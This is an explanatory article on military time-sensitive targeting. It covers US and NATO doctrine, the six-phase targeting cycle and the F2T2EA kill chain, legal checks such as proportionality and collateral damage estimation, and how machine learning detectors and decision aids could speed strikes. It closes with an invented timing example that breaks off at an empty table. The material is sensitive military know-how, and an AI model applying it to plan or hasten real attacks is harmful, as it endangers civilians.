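# Time-sensitive targeting and the use of machine learning to speed it up

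## Targets, the targeting cycle and decision aids

Time-sensitive targeting is the military practice of finding and striking targets so important to a commander, and often exposed so briefly, that the commander diverts sensors and weapons from other work to deal with them. The standard example is a mobile missile launcher that fires and then drives off. Armed forces have long tried to shorten the time between seeing such a target and hitting it, and they now look to machine learning for help, for example in software that detects vehicles in drone video or proposes which aircraft should attack. Time-sensitive targeting is part of a larger, slower system for choosing targets, which provides most of the safeguards that a fast strike puts under strain.

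The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (September 2018), the American military's manual on targeting, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for attack or some other action. A target may be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something intangible, such as a computer network's data. Targeting is the work of selecting targets, ranking them by priority and matching a suitable response to each. The response may be a bomb, a radio broadcast or a meeting with the moderate leaders of an armed group.

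NATO's definition is broader. As the American delegation summarises it in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), it covers any area, structure, object, person or group on which a force can produce a physical or psychological effect, including a change in attitudes. That wording does not require the target to do anything for the enemy, so the United States entered a formal reservation and keeps the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. Germany objected for the opposite reason. It reads the 2021 edition as confining targets to the adversary and prefers the older text, under which any actor in the commander's plan could be a target. The difference rarely matters for strikes on launchers and armed men. American and allied doctrine agree that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack.

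### The joint targeting cycle

A joint operation involves several armed services, and the officer in overall command is the joint force commander. The commander's staff chooses and attacks targets through a cycle of six phases. NATO follows the same cycle with slightly different names. A campaign against an enemy's ballistic missiles shows how the phases fit together.

In phase 1, the commander sets objectives and issues guidance on which kinds of target come first, which ones qualify as time-sensitive, what counts as adequate identification, and who else may approve targets. In phase 2, target development, analysts study the missile force as a system of launch vehicles, resupply trucks, command links, weather radars, fuel stores and roads, and ask which parts the enemy can least do without and which are easiest to disrupt. They keep an electronic folder on each candidate target, and the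 candidates that pass review go onto a target list. In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons or other means to the vulnerable parts of each target and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians.

In phase 4, planners draw a line across the draft target list where they expect resources to run out, since the list may hold more targets than the force can reach in the period. The commander then approves the list, with or without changes, and the air, land and sea components assign aircraft, munitions and sensors. In phase 5, units plan their missions in detail and carry them out. In phase 6, combat assessment, analysts judge what damage the attack did, how the weapons performed and whether to strike again, and the commander uses their findings to update the guidance.

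The phases overlap, and staffs often run several at once. The sequence works well for a fixed target such as a bridge, but a mobile launcher may move before staffs can complete it. Planners can settle priorities, suitable weapons and acceptable risk for launchers as a class before locating any of them, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise them to coordinate and decide as much as they can in advance. The rest has to happen in phase 5, after a sensor detects a particular launcher. Staffs then work through a shorter engagement cycle of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The doctrinal term for this is dynamic targeting, as opposed to deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that planners have already selected for attack.

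### Legal duties and the checks before an attack

Three duties under the law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, govern any attack in an armed conflict.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

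Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

As precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or at least reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the objective turns out not to be military or the harm looks excessive. NATO explains "feasible" as what is practically possible given the circumstances and the information reasonably available.

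The words "in the circumstances at the time" are important because a correct judgement about a target can go out of date within the hour. Soldiers who move into a school make it a military objective, and when they move out it may stop being one.

Rules of engagement are directives from a competent military authority that set out when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue fighting. They reflect both law and policy, including political choices such as a ban on strikes near a border. NATO states that targeting guidance may be stricter than the law of war for policy reasons, but never looser. An American commander who finds the rules too tight for a mission can ask for supplemental measures, which grant further authority.

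The no-strike list is a register of places and objects protected by law or the rules of engagement, including hospitals, schools, religious and cultural sites, and the embassies of countries outside the conflict. Staffs keep it separate from the restricted target list, which holds valid targets that may be attacked only under certain conditions, such as without cluster munitions. An entry on the no-strike list can change status when its use changes, but the allies disagree about when a site loses protection. Under NATO's text, a hospital stays protected as long as it treats patients, even if the enemy also runs a command post inside it. The United States rejected that passage, arguing that it would let an enemy shield any headquarters by placing it beside a working ward. It considers a hospital used this way a military objective, although proportionality and precautions still limit what an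 attacker may do to it.

Positive identification means identifying a target by observing and analysing its characteristics. The means include visual recognition, electronic sensors and the "friend or foe" transponders that aircraft carry; NATO adds biometric devices. NATO requires reasonable certainty that the target is a valid military objective, and divides identification into function and location. Knowing a lorry's exact position does not meet this standard if its purpose is unknown. When doubt remains, NATO's doctrine is to presume that an object normally put to civilian use is not contributing to military action. The United States, in its 2021 reservations, denied that customary law contains any such presumption and argued that it might require more certainty than combat allows.

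Target validation checks that a target meets the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. For planned targets, a board does this in phase 2. In a dynamic engagement, operations staff do it at the "target" step, shortly before the attack. Both rely on intelligence that others have gathered. American doctrine provides a separate procedure, vetting, in which intelligence agencies comment on whether analysts have understood a target correctly. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets with a high risk of error because the agencies could not keep up if they had to vet every target. A target may therefore pass validation based on a description that no outside agency has examined.

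Collateral damage estimation is the standard method for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects before a strike. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, planners look at the likely effects of different weapons and recommend ways to reduce the damage. They consider what is near the target, then vary the weapon, the method of attack or the timing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) covers both this procedure and the no-strike rules; later editions exist, including one from July 2024. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one, although the technical weapons data behind it usually stay with the countries that own the weapons. Analysts need a qualification, which they earn in a five-day course of about 40 hours, including 12 hours of practical exercises, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus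 (2026).

An estimate informs the judgement of proportionality but does not replace it. American doctrine rules out deciding to strike on casualty figures alone, and when the expected damage exceeds the limits for a theatre of operations, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise describes the method as an aid to decisions, not a restrictive framework. The Joint Chiefs warn that small changes in a situation can make an estimate of weapon effects unreliable, so a figure for a launcher in a field at night is of little use once the launcher is beside a market at noon. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the model, which may overstate likely casualties in some cases and understate them in others.

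### Detectors, decision aids and autonomous weapons

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of written rules. To write rules for recognising tanks, a programmer would try to describe a tank's hull, turret, tracks and heat pattern. With machine learning, engineers collect thousands of images in which people have marked the tanks, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a mathematical model's numbers until its output mostly matches the marks. For a new image, the finished model usually produces a label with a score. Often nobody can say exactly which features of the image led to that output. The score reflects how the image compares with the training examples, and if those showed tanks in desert sun, results for tanks under snow may be poor.

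*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates software that supports military decisions to the 1970s, when it ran on intricate decision trees, and describes a shift since then from handwritten rules to training on data. The paper's main criticism is that people argue over military "AI" as if it were one thing, when an objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. In targeting, people most often confuse three kinds of system.

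A detector marks objects in sensor data, such as a vehicle of a certain class at a certain place, but doesn't recommend what to do about them. A decision aid, in the narrow sense, recommends an action. It may rank twenty vehicles by importance, or pair one of them with an aircraft that has enough fuel and the right bomb. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without a person approving the particular attack. The same trained model could serve in all three, feeding an analyst's screen, a ranking program or a drone's guidance system, so they differ in how the output is used and who has to act on it.

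Detectors and decision aids both leave the decision to attack with a person, and the term "decision aid" often covers both. Commercial products freely combine the two. According to Wood and colleagues, MetaConstellation, a platform from the American software company Palantir, combines image models that detect and track vehicles with user-defined alerts and, by Palantir's account, a plain-language query function that returns recommendations.

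A detector does only part of one of the checks above. It can supply an object's location and class, which helps with positive identification, but someone must still establish the object's function, such as whether a lorry carries rockets or flour. A decision aid's recommendation carries more risk in one respect, because it looks like the conclusion of a process of reasoning. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, among the common objections to such systems.

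American doctrine gives mixed advice on automation. An appendix to the 2018 manual, concerned mostly with databases and planning tools, urges commanders to automate the steps of targeting where possible but warns them against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". It says an automated flow of information matters even more when targets are fleeting. But fleeting targets generate rapidly changing and perishable data, which the appendix lists a page or so later among the things poorly suited to automation, because a user may receive a figure without knowing its weaknesses.

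By attacking quickly, a force can destroy a missile launcher before it moves or fires again. Speed may also protect civilians, since less can change between the last look at a target and the impact. But the time between detection and attack is also when an analyst works out what a vehicle is for, a specialist runs the damage estimate, or somebody notices children in the yard. A force can pass messages between headquarters faster without putting civilians at greater risk, but spending less time watching a house might endanger them.

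## What makes a target time-sensitive

A target is time-sensitive because a commander has decided to treat it that way. In their 2018 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define a time-sensitive target (TST) as a target or set of targets that the joint force commander has validated and that is so threatening or so important to the mission that the commander dedicates sensors and weapons to it or diverts them from other targets. The definition sets no time limit. A launcher that will drive off in ten minutes is a fleeting target, but it is not a TST if the commander has given launchers no special priority.

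The Joint Chiefs give two reasons why a time-sensitive target may need an immediate response. It may pose, or soon pose, a direct danger to friendly forces or noncombatants, or it may be a valuable target that will soon be out of reach. The first reason can apply even to a target that will stay within reach.

Diverting forces to a TST leaves other tasks undone. An aircraft that goes after a launcher can't bomb the depot it took off to bomb, and a drone that follows the launcher stops watching something else. A hurried attack is also more likely to hit civilians or friendly troops. Only the joint force commander may validate a TST, and by doing so accepts the higher risk. It makes sense to reserve this decision for one officer, because the sensors and weapons belong to several components and the commander of one might overlook what another loses when its forces are diverted.

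The words "set of targets" let the commander validate a whole class, such as loaded launchers of a certain type, before anyone has found one. After a detection, staffs must still confirm that the object belongs to the class and carry out the usual legal checks on that particular attack.

Staffs assess how briefly a target will be exposed separately from its other properties. They estimate its dwell time, meaning how long it will stay in one place, and its identifiable time, meaning how long it can be recognised as a threat before it blends in with other objects. A launcher with its missile raised is easy to recognise, but under a tarpaulin in traffic it may look like any other lorry. These estimates help staffs judge the window of vulnerability, the period during which a force can locate and strike the target.

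### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The choice between deliberate and dynamic targeting depends mainly on timing. Deliberate targeting produces two kinds of planned target:

- A scheduled target has a set time of attack, such as a bridge that aircraft will bomb at 02:00.
- An on-call target has a planned attack but no set time. The commander expects to locate the target early enough to use the plan.

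Dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24-hour period, deals with two kinds of target of opportunity:

- An unscheduled target is already known and on a target list, but planners did not select it for the current cycle. Perhaps nobody nominated it, it ranked too low, or staff thought it would be out of reach. A change in its priority or accessibility may make it worth attacking now.
- An unanticipated target is one that staff did not know about or did not expect to find in the area. They evaluate it and either engage it in the current cycle or pass it on for fuller study.

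The on-call target belongs partly to both methods, since staffs plan the attack through deliberate targeting but normally carry it out through dynamic targeting.

The Joint Chiefs require the same general rigour from intelligence staff in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but they allow staff to describe a dynamic target in less detail before the attack. They consider such a target fully developed once the intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements. Staff will therefore have already studied an on-call launcher's function, its weak points and the weapons that suit it, but they may have only a few minutes of video of an unanticipated vehicle.

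The 2018 manual is inconsistent about which method applies to TSTs. On page I-10, the Joint Chiefs write that TSTs are normally known but not located, and that forces must engage them through dynamic targeting. On page II-34, they allow either deliberate or dynamic targeting, and say only that forces tend to use dynamic targeting because TSTs are often fleeting. The stricter wording suits their example, mobile ballistic missiles, because nobody can schedule an attack on a launcher without knowing where it will be, but it suits fixed sites poorly. NATO allows either method, depending on the time available, and describes pre-planned on-call attacks as one of the two usual ways to deal with a TST. The on-call category largely reconciles the two American passages, because it combines deliberate preparation with dynamic execution.

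### Component-critical, sensitive, high-value and high-payoff targets

Component commanders, who lead the air, land, maritime or special operations forces, may nominate targets as TSTs. The joint force commander can refuse a nomination even if the target meets the criteria. The target may then become a component-critical target, which the component commander still wants to hit quickly, perhaps with help from other components. Two launchers with the same dwell time and missiles could therefore carry different labels only because of the joint force commander's decision. In NATO's scheme, component-critical targets may rank close behind TSTs among a component's priorities.

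Sensitive targets are a different category from TSTs, despite the similar name. In American doctrine, a target is sensitive if the planned action against it warrants review and approval by the President or the Secretary of Defense. The usual reasons are a high probability of civilian harm, political or diplomatic consequences, environmental hazards or a hostile public reaction. NATO's equivalent needs review and approval at the alliance's strategic level, by a member state, or both. A target can be both sensitive and time-sensitive, as in the Joint Chiefs' example of a ballistic missile site where the collateral damage estimate exceeds the limits in the rules of engagement. The missile threat calls for a fast attack, but because of the estimate, a higher and probably slower authority must make the decision.

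A high-value target is something the enemy commander needs in order to succeed. A high-payoff target is a high-value target whose loss would contribute significantly to the success of the friendly plan. An enemy's coastal radars might be essential to its commander, but destroying them would do little to help a force that plans to attack overland. Time-sensitive targets and component-critical targets are usually special types of high-payoff target. Planners can put most high-payoff targets in the normal targeting cycle, so they don't need to divert forces to attack them.

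### From "time-critical" to "time-sensitive"

In the 1990s, American forces used the term "time-critical target". The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Targeting* (1997) was a manual for the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force, published six years after the coalition's hunt for Iraqi Scud launchers. *Targeting*, which the Army numbered FM 90-36, defines a time-critical target as a lucrative, fleeting target of such high priority that the joint force commander or a component commander designates it as requiring immediate response. It lists "time-sensitive", "emerging", "perishable" and "short dwell" as synonyms.

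Even then, a short exposure was not enough to make a target time-critical. The authors describe a friendly aircraft that happens to spot an enemy command vehicle moving in the open. This vehicle is a target of opportunity, and becomes time-critical only if a commander has made such vehicles a high priority. Targets also did not have to be mobile. A bridge that had stood for weeks could qualify if commanders had left it intact to channel enemy movement and now wanted to cut off the enemy's escape.

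The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued *Joint Doctrine for Targeting* (2002) as Joint Publication 3-60 and published further editions in 2007, 2013 and 2018. The 2018 edition distinguishes component-critical targets from the TSTs that a joint force commander validates. This gives component commanders a label for their own urgent targets but doesn't let them claim the whole force's resources, which the 1997 definition might have allowed. The 2018 edition also added a discussion of how one component attacks a TST inside another's area of operations. The air commander, for instance, has to coordinate with the land or maritime commander responsible for that area.

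Between 1997 and 2018 the core of the American definition also changed, from a need for immediate response to the diversion of sensors and weapons. NATO's definition stays closer to the older American one. It covers targets that require an immediate response because they endanger friendly forces, or because they are lucrative and fleeting and their destruction is a high priority for the campaign. The definition also includes a lack of time to follow the standard targeting timeline. The commander's power to designate TSTs is in an annex rather than in the definition. A meeting that analysts have expected for two weeks could satisfy the newer American definition but fits NATO's less well, because planners would have had time for the usual process.

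A newer edition may have replaced the 2018 text, but online access to current joint publications requires a Common Access Card, the American military's identity card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), a chart of the publication series. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) lists Joint Publication 3-60 without a date. It cites newer versions of the instructions on target development and collateral damage than were current in 2018, so at least the supporting rules have changed. The concept is still in use. Officers on the ten-day course have a one-hour lesson on the engagement cycle and its use against "dynamic and time sensitive targets". For detailed procedures, the 2018 manual refers readers to a separate multi-service manual on dynamic targeting, whose 2022 edition appears to be restricted.

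### What the commander settles in advance

Fast attacks depend on decisions commanders make before anyone finds a target. Besides the criteria, priorities and identification standards in the phase 1 guidance, the joint force commander decides who may approve an attack on a TST and how much risk is acceptable. The commander also arranges for components to talk directly instead of passing every message up and down the chain of command.

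In NATO operations, the North Atlantic Council, where member states make the alliance's political decisions, approves broad sets of targets, and the joint force commander may designate TSTs only within those sets. If a new kind of target outside them appears during the operation, the commander must refer it to the Council through the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, NATO's top operational commander. NATO also tells commanders to limit the number of TST categories, because the priorities may otherwise become meaningless.

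Staffs record the commander's choices in a TST matrix, a table that operators can consult when a target appears. The sample in Annex A of NATO's 2021 doctrine has five rows, shown here in shortened form.

| Priority | Target | Who may approve the attack | Authorised collateral damage level | Main instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, immediate | High-threat surface-to-air missile | Component commander | 4 | Attack with any available asset if it threatens, or will soon threaten, the planned air missions |
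| 2, immediate | Loaded launcher for a Nodong, a North Korean ballistic missile | Joint force commander | 5 | Attack at once with any available asset if NATO forces or key infrastructure are in range |
| 3, immediate | Loaded launcher for a Scud, a Soviet-designed ballistic missile | Joint force commander | 5 | As for the Nodong launcher |
| 4, as soon as possible | National political leaders | Supreme Allied Commander Europe | 5 | Limit the leader's control, or capture the leader |
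| 5, as soon as possible | Military leaders | Component commander | 4 | Capture, limit control or kill, but kill only if detention is not possible |

Other columns give the applicable rules of engagement, the risk to friendly forces and the staff whose input is needed for positive identification. The sample lists detention as one of the desired effects against a Scud launcher, which is probably a clerical error.

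NATO gives an "immediate" target priority over all planned targets. Enemy leaders belong to the "as soon as possible" group, which must not interfere with priority targets on the approved list, so NATO's planners can call a leader a TST without disrupting the most important planned missions. Under the American definition, by contrast, a target is time-sensitive if a commander is ready to divert forces to it.

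The third column shows how far the commander has delegated approval. NATO recommends delegating it to the lowest practical level but accepts that a commander may have to keep it for political reasons. In the sample, a component commander can approve an attack on an air-defence missile, while the joint force commander keeps the decision on ballistic missile launchers. National rules may also require the country that owns the aircraft to approve its part separately, even when a NATO commander has full authority to approve the strike. The Joint Chiefs recommend giving authority to the headquarters that has the best information and direct communications with the crews who will attack.

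Accepting risk in advance is harder, because the commander must do so without knowing where the target will turn up. The Joint Chiefs ask commanders to weigh the danger to civilians and friendly forces, and the disruption to planned missions, against the harm that might follow if the target escapes. They suggest that a commander in a major war may accept more risk to both groups to hit an enemy's weapons of mass destruction quickly, while in a limited operation the possible civilian harm may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

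In its 1997 guidance, the Air Land Sea Application Center told commanders to balance the threat from a time-critical target against the potential for fratricide, meaning attacks on one's own side. It also allowed a component, in rare cases, to strike without first informing the others. The corresponding passage of the 2018 manual lists both collateral damage and friendly fire as risks to weigh against the threat.

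NATO permits a commander to accept a higher level of risk for certain time-sensitive targets and engage them as soon as a sensor detects them, but each attack must still comply with the law of war. An entry of "5" in the matrix sets how much estimated damage the approving commander may authorise. A staff officer still needs a damage estimate for the target's current location, such as the street where a launcher is parked, and the approving commander must still judge whether the attack is proportionate.

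### Five cases

The doctrine fits mobile missile launchers best. Planners know the enemy has launchers, so they can prepare an on-call attack, but they don't know where any one launcher will appear. Under the sample matrix, a loaded Nodong launcher within range of NATO forces qualifies for immediate attack. An empty launcher, or a loaded one out of range of anything important, does not qualify unless the commander has added a row that covers it. It may be hard to tell from the air whether a launcher is loaded, so whether the priority applies depends on how confident the staff are in their identification.

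The Joint Chiefs give the example of a newly detected ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the joint force. In their example, a commander might accept high risk and want immediate action against the ship wherever it is found. A ship may remain visible for days, so the urgency comes mainly from the distance left between it and the force. The ship may well be a sensitive target too, since an attack could release chemical or radioactive material. If so, the President or the Secretary of Defense may have to approve the action, however high the ship is on the commander's list.

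**A leader whose location has just become known.** The Joint Chiefs' other example is an enemy leader whom the force has long sought. The time available to strike depends on how long the leader stays, and an hour's delay may mean weeks of further searching. Being on the TST list doesn't make the leader a lawful target. A general in the enemy's armed forces is a combatant, but a minister may be a protected civilian. The two also differ in the sample matrix, where only the Supreme Allied Commander can approve targeting a political leader.

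Suppose a drone crew sees armed men climb into a truck that no analyst has recorded. The truck is an unanticipated target and may be out of sight within minutes, but it isn't a time-sensitive target unless the joint force commander has validated a class of targets that includes it. Staff can still use dynamic targeting if the truck meets the commander's objectives and passes the legal checks, but they have no automatic right to divert aircraft from other missions. The land commander might treat the truck as a component-critical target. If the fighters are about to open fire on friendly troops, the troops can act in self-defence without going through the targeting process.

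A fixed building that hosts a short meeting can be a time-sensitive target (TST) if the joint force commander has given the meeting or its participants enough priority. The building may have had a target folder for years, but the meeting lasts perhaps an hour. Planners who expect the meeting can choose a weapon and estimate the damage beforehand, then hold the attack on call until a sensor confirms that the participants have arrived. Their estimate has to cover everyone in the building at that hour, including any families who live upstairs. If only the meeting makes the building a lawful target, an aircraft that arrives ten minutes after the participants leave may no longer have a lawful target there.

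## The six steps of a dynamic engagement

When a sensor picks up a possible target outside the day's plan, staff work through the engagement cycle of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff shorten this to F2T2EA. It is colloquially called the "kill chain", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*.

Staff may repeat steps in the chain or carry out several at once. Find, fix, track and assess depend mainly on sensors and analysts, while target and engage need more people, weapons and command decisions. Time-sensitive targets go through the same steps as less important targets of opportunity, and the U.S. Air Force distinguishes them only by priority. If an attack on a target is already planned, staff use the steps to confirm, change or cancel earlier decisions.

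U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Commander's Handbook for Joint Time-Sensitive Targeting* (2002), a supplement to official doctrine, gives an earlier American version of the steps: detect, locate, identify, decide, strike and assess. It has no tracking step, and it separates locating a target from identifying it. The current cycle combines both in "fix", so a tool that speeds up the fix may only supply coordinates sooner, without speeding up identification.

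### Find

Staff prepare for the find step before there is anything to detect. They start from the commander's priorities and a study of the enemy and the terrain that identifies where launchers are likely to appear. A collection plan then assigns sensors to watch those places. The first detection may come from an aircraft's targeting camera, a radar warning receiver or a special forces team. Staff also use one source to direct another, for example by pointing a drone's camera at the wood where a radio signal came from.

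A detection becomes an "emerging target" once it meets enough criteria to deserve evaluation. Staff often don't know at this stage how important it is or how soon it will leave. The Joint Chiefs give them five options:

- treat it as a potential target that needs dynamic targeting, and go on to fix it
- match it to a target they have already planned for, and confirm or change the planned action
- pass it to deliberate targeting, because it can wait
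- keep examining it
- discard it, or put it on the no-strike list.

The step fails most obviously when no sensor covers the right road, or when the launcher's crew has hidden it well. Too many detections can also cause trouble, since every lorry that resembles a launcher takes up a camera and an analyst for a few minutes. If staff discard a real launcher, they may not find out until it fires.

### Fix

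In this step, staff turn more sensors on the potential target and combine the data. This should give them a positive identification, a location accurate enough for the weapon, and an estimate of the window of vulnerability, which is how long they have to attack the target.

The U.S. Air Force describes three levels of combat identification. Staff first establish whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is, and finally, when possible, what it intends to do, judging for example by its movement relative to friendly forces. Its apparent intent can raise its priority, and staff may reclassify it as a time-sensitive target because of the threat. NATO notes that a commander may need data from several sensors to be confident enough to authorise an attack on a target in a town.

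Some bombs steer themselves to a set of coordinates, so any error in the coordinates shifts the point of impact. NATO allows only specially certified staff to measure these coordinates. The alliance doesn't have this capability itself and relies on member states, so an allied headquarters may have to wait for a national one.

The window of vulnerability depends on the attacker as well as the target. When a launcher drives off, the window closes for a force that has only coordinate-seeking bombs, but it may stay open for one with a missile that can follow a moving vehicle. Staff also have to allow for the age of their information, because if a picture takes five minutes to reach them, five minutes of the window have already passed.

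Their estimate of the window determines how quickly everyone else has to work, which sensors and weapons they divert, and how they assess the risk. If the estimate is too long, the weapon may arrive after the launcher has gone, and if it is too short, they may rush the later checks unnecessarily.

A wrong identification is more dangerous than either, because the target step starts from an object that staff have already identified. Legal advisers and damage analysts may do their work correctly and still clear an attack on the wrong vehicle.

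### Track

Tracking begins once staff have a definite fix and ends when they know whether the attack had the desired effect, so it runs alongside the target and engage steps. Some targets need continuous watching from the moment of detection. Staff decide which sensors should stay on the target and update the window of vulnerability as the target's behaviour changes.

The sensor crew also has to watch what surrounds the target. NATO uses tracking to maintain positive identification and to learn the "pattern of life", the routine movements of civilians nearby. For example, a launcher may be parked on a currently empty road that schoolchildren use at three o'clock.

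If the crew loses the target, the Joint Chiefs expect staff to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step too. Positive identification applies to one particular object. While a crew watches a lorry without a break, they can be confident it is the one analysts identified ten minutes ago. If it enters a tunnel and two similar lorries come out, the crew no longer knows which one carries the missile, so analysts have to identify it again. If no lorry comes out, the search starts over. The old coordinates, and any damage estimate based on them, may also be wrong.

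Cloud, buildings, low fuel or a more urgent task elsewhere can break a track. Losing the picture is obvious to everyone. It is worse if the crew starts following the wrong lorry without noticing, because nobody then has a reason to repeat the fix.

### Target

Most of the checks before an attack take place in the target step. The staff start with an identified and located target, a list of available weapons and sensors, and restrictions on the attack. The restrictions include the rules of engagement, the no-strike and restricted target lists, the collateral damage guidance and the boundaries between components.

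Operations staff begin by validating the target. A later section covers what the law requires of that check. Other specialists choose a weapon, work out how to use it to get the desired effect, and estimate the collateral damage. If the target contains chemical, biological or radioactive material, they also estimate what an attack would release.

Staff must also deconflict the attack, which means making sure it won't interfere with other friendly activity. An artillery shell might cross the path of an aircraft, a patrol might be hiding near the launcher, or two components might be about to attack the same vehicle. In 2002, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command, the joint air operations centre and the Army's liaison detachment there could do this only by talking or exchanging paper.

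The step ends with a decision by whoever has the authority to approve the attack. By then the staff should also have put the target data into a form the attacking unit can use and requested sensors to observe the result. NATO lists timely access to a legal adviser and a political adviser among the conditions for success against time-sensitive targets.

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this step "can be time-consuming" because it has so many requirements. Some depend on one another. Analysts can't finish a damage estimate without knowing the weapon and the location, and a legal adviser needs the estimate to advise on proportionality. If the aircraft with the chosen bomb runs low on fuel and its replacement carries a larger bomb, the analysts have to redo the estimate.

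This step can properly end in a decision not to attack. It fails if the decision comes after the launcher has left, or if someone approves an attack based on information that went out of date while staff were passing it around.

### Engage

Headquarters now sends an order to a particular aircraft, ship or battery. The Joint Chiefs require that the people carrying out the attack receive the order and understand it. The component in charge monitors the engagement, and combat identification continues throughout in case something changes that affects the decision. The crew may be the first to see such a change, such as a bus pulling up beside the launcher.

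The attack can still fail at this point. A radio link may drop, a crew may aim at the wrong vehicle, or the launcher may move while the bomb is falling. Civilians may also arrive when it is too late to divert the weapon.

NATO's version of the cycle adds a step called "exploit" between engage and assess. An attack may give troops a chance to search a wrecked command vehicle for documents, for example, and staff are supposed to plan for such opportunities beforehand.

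### Assess

The Joint Targeting School (2017) teaches battle damage assessment in three phases. In the first, staff make an initial assessment of whether the weapon hit and roughly how much damage it did. In the second, analysts use all available intelligence to judge more carefully whether the target still works. In the third, they consider the effect on the wider system, such as an enemy's whole missile force.

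Only the first phase is likely to be quick enough to help in a fleeting engagement. Early reports are often visual and come from a single source. The enemy may use camouflage or deception to make the damage look lighter or heavier than it is. Visible damage and lost function can also differ, since a launcher with an intact cab can't fire if the blast has bent the frame that raises its missile. Analysts attach a confidence level to their assessment of physical damage:

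- "confirmed" means at least 95 per cent
- "probable" means more than 50 per cent
- "possible" means less than 50 per cent.

The Joint Chiefs advise against recommending a second attack on this first information alone. However, a commander may authorise one after a confirmed miss if the target's priority justifies it and a weapon is available. NATO calls a rapid initial assessment vital for time-sensitive targets because the chance to attack again may soon pass. If staff wrongly report success, the launcher may fire again, while a wrong report of failure may lead to a second strike on a wreck, where people may have come to help the injured.

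Staff also assess and report collateral damage at this stage. A single view from above may show a burnt launcher clearly but not the people under a collapsed roof next door.

### How commanders save time

The U.S. Air Force warns that targeting may have to be completed within minutes. Much of its advice on meeting that deadline concerns what planners do the day before. They can keep aircraft on alert with tankers to refuel them, or load bombs onto fighters that are flying air-defence missions. They can also agree on routes for cruise missiles and on "kill boxes", areas that simplify coordination between the forces attacking in them. NATO adds that if intelligence on likely target locations is good enough, components may place sensors and strike aircraft nearby in advance. Even with these preparations, planners cannot know beforehand who will be near a target when it appears.

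Staff can also work on several tasks at once. For example, operations staff can look for an available aircraft while analysts are still confirming the target's identity. The U.S. Air Force recommends this and would ideally have one team handle all dynamic targets, since separate teams may not share what they know. Tasks overlap most when one aircraft carries both a camera and weapons. Its crew may find and fix a target almost simultaneously, and the Joint Chiefs foresee much shorter coordination and approval in such cases. The same crew may detect, identify and attack the target, so fewer people are in a position to notice a mistake.

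Delegating approval to the headquarters with the best information saves time too, but only if the officers there understand what the joint force commander wants and how much risk is acceptable. A local headquarters may also know little about what other components are doing. NATO therefore keeps a coordination cell at the joint headquarters to monitor every potential engagement of a time-sensitive target and settle disputes between components.

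Officially, none of these methods lowers the standard of the work. The U.S. Air Force says dynamic targeting differs from deliberate targeting in the timing of its steps but not in their substance. The Joint Chiefs likewise allow a less detailed description but keep the general standard of diligence. In 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command also expected staff to perform every phase, just faster, except in "unique" cases that the joint force commander specified. The 2018 manual's passage on compressed decisions does not repeat that exception. So if staff can't meet the operational and legal requirements while the window is open, they should let the target go.

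### An invented example

The Joint Chiefs set no standard duration for any step, and the detailed procedures are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which has restricted distribution. The example below and all its figures are therefore invented.

A missile crew halts its launcher for 20 minutes. The attackers can hit it only while it stands still, so the window of vulnerability is 20 minutes. They take 3 minutes to find the launcher and 8 to fix its position. The target step takes 15 minutes, made up of 4 for the collateral damage estimate, 3 for the legal check, 5 for deconfliction and 3 for approval. Engaging the launcher takes another 10. Tracking adds no time, because it runs alongside the other steps. If the staff do everything else in sequence, they need 36 minutes, and the bomb lands 16 minutes after the launcher has left.

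Suppose new software cuts the find step to half a minute and the fix step to 4 minutes. The total falls to 29.5 minutes, which is still 9.5 minutes too long. Even if finding and fixing took no time, the other two steps would need 25 minutes. To hit the launcher without changing anything else, the staff would have to complete the target step in 5.5 minutes instead of 15, and deconfliction alone takes 5 minutes.

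The software has thus made the checks more of an obstacle. When the force was 16 minutes too slow, there was little point in hurrying the legal adviser. Now the gap is smaller, and the checks and the aircraft's flight take up most of the remaining time. Nobody can make the aircraft much faster, but an officer can ask for a rougher damage estimate or approve the attack before the legal adviser has finished. The fix step may also have become less reliable, if the software saved its 4 minutes by reducing the time an analyst spent looking at the vehicle.

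Staff can save time by doing some tasks in parallel. The legal adviser needs the damage estimate, so those two tasks must still be done in sequence and take 7 minutes, but other staff can finish the 5 minutes of deconfliction in the meantime. With 3 minutes for approval, the target step falls from 15 minutes to 10, although each specialist has as long as before. The force can also send the aircraft towards the launcher when the target step begins. If 7 of the 10 minutes for engagement are flying time, only 3 remain after approval.

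| Minutes | All in sequence | Faster find and fix | Checks also in parallel | Aircraft also sent early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
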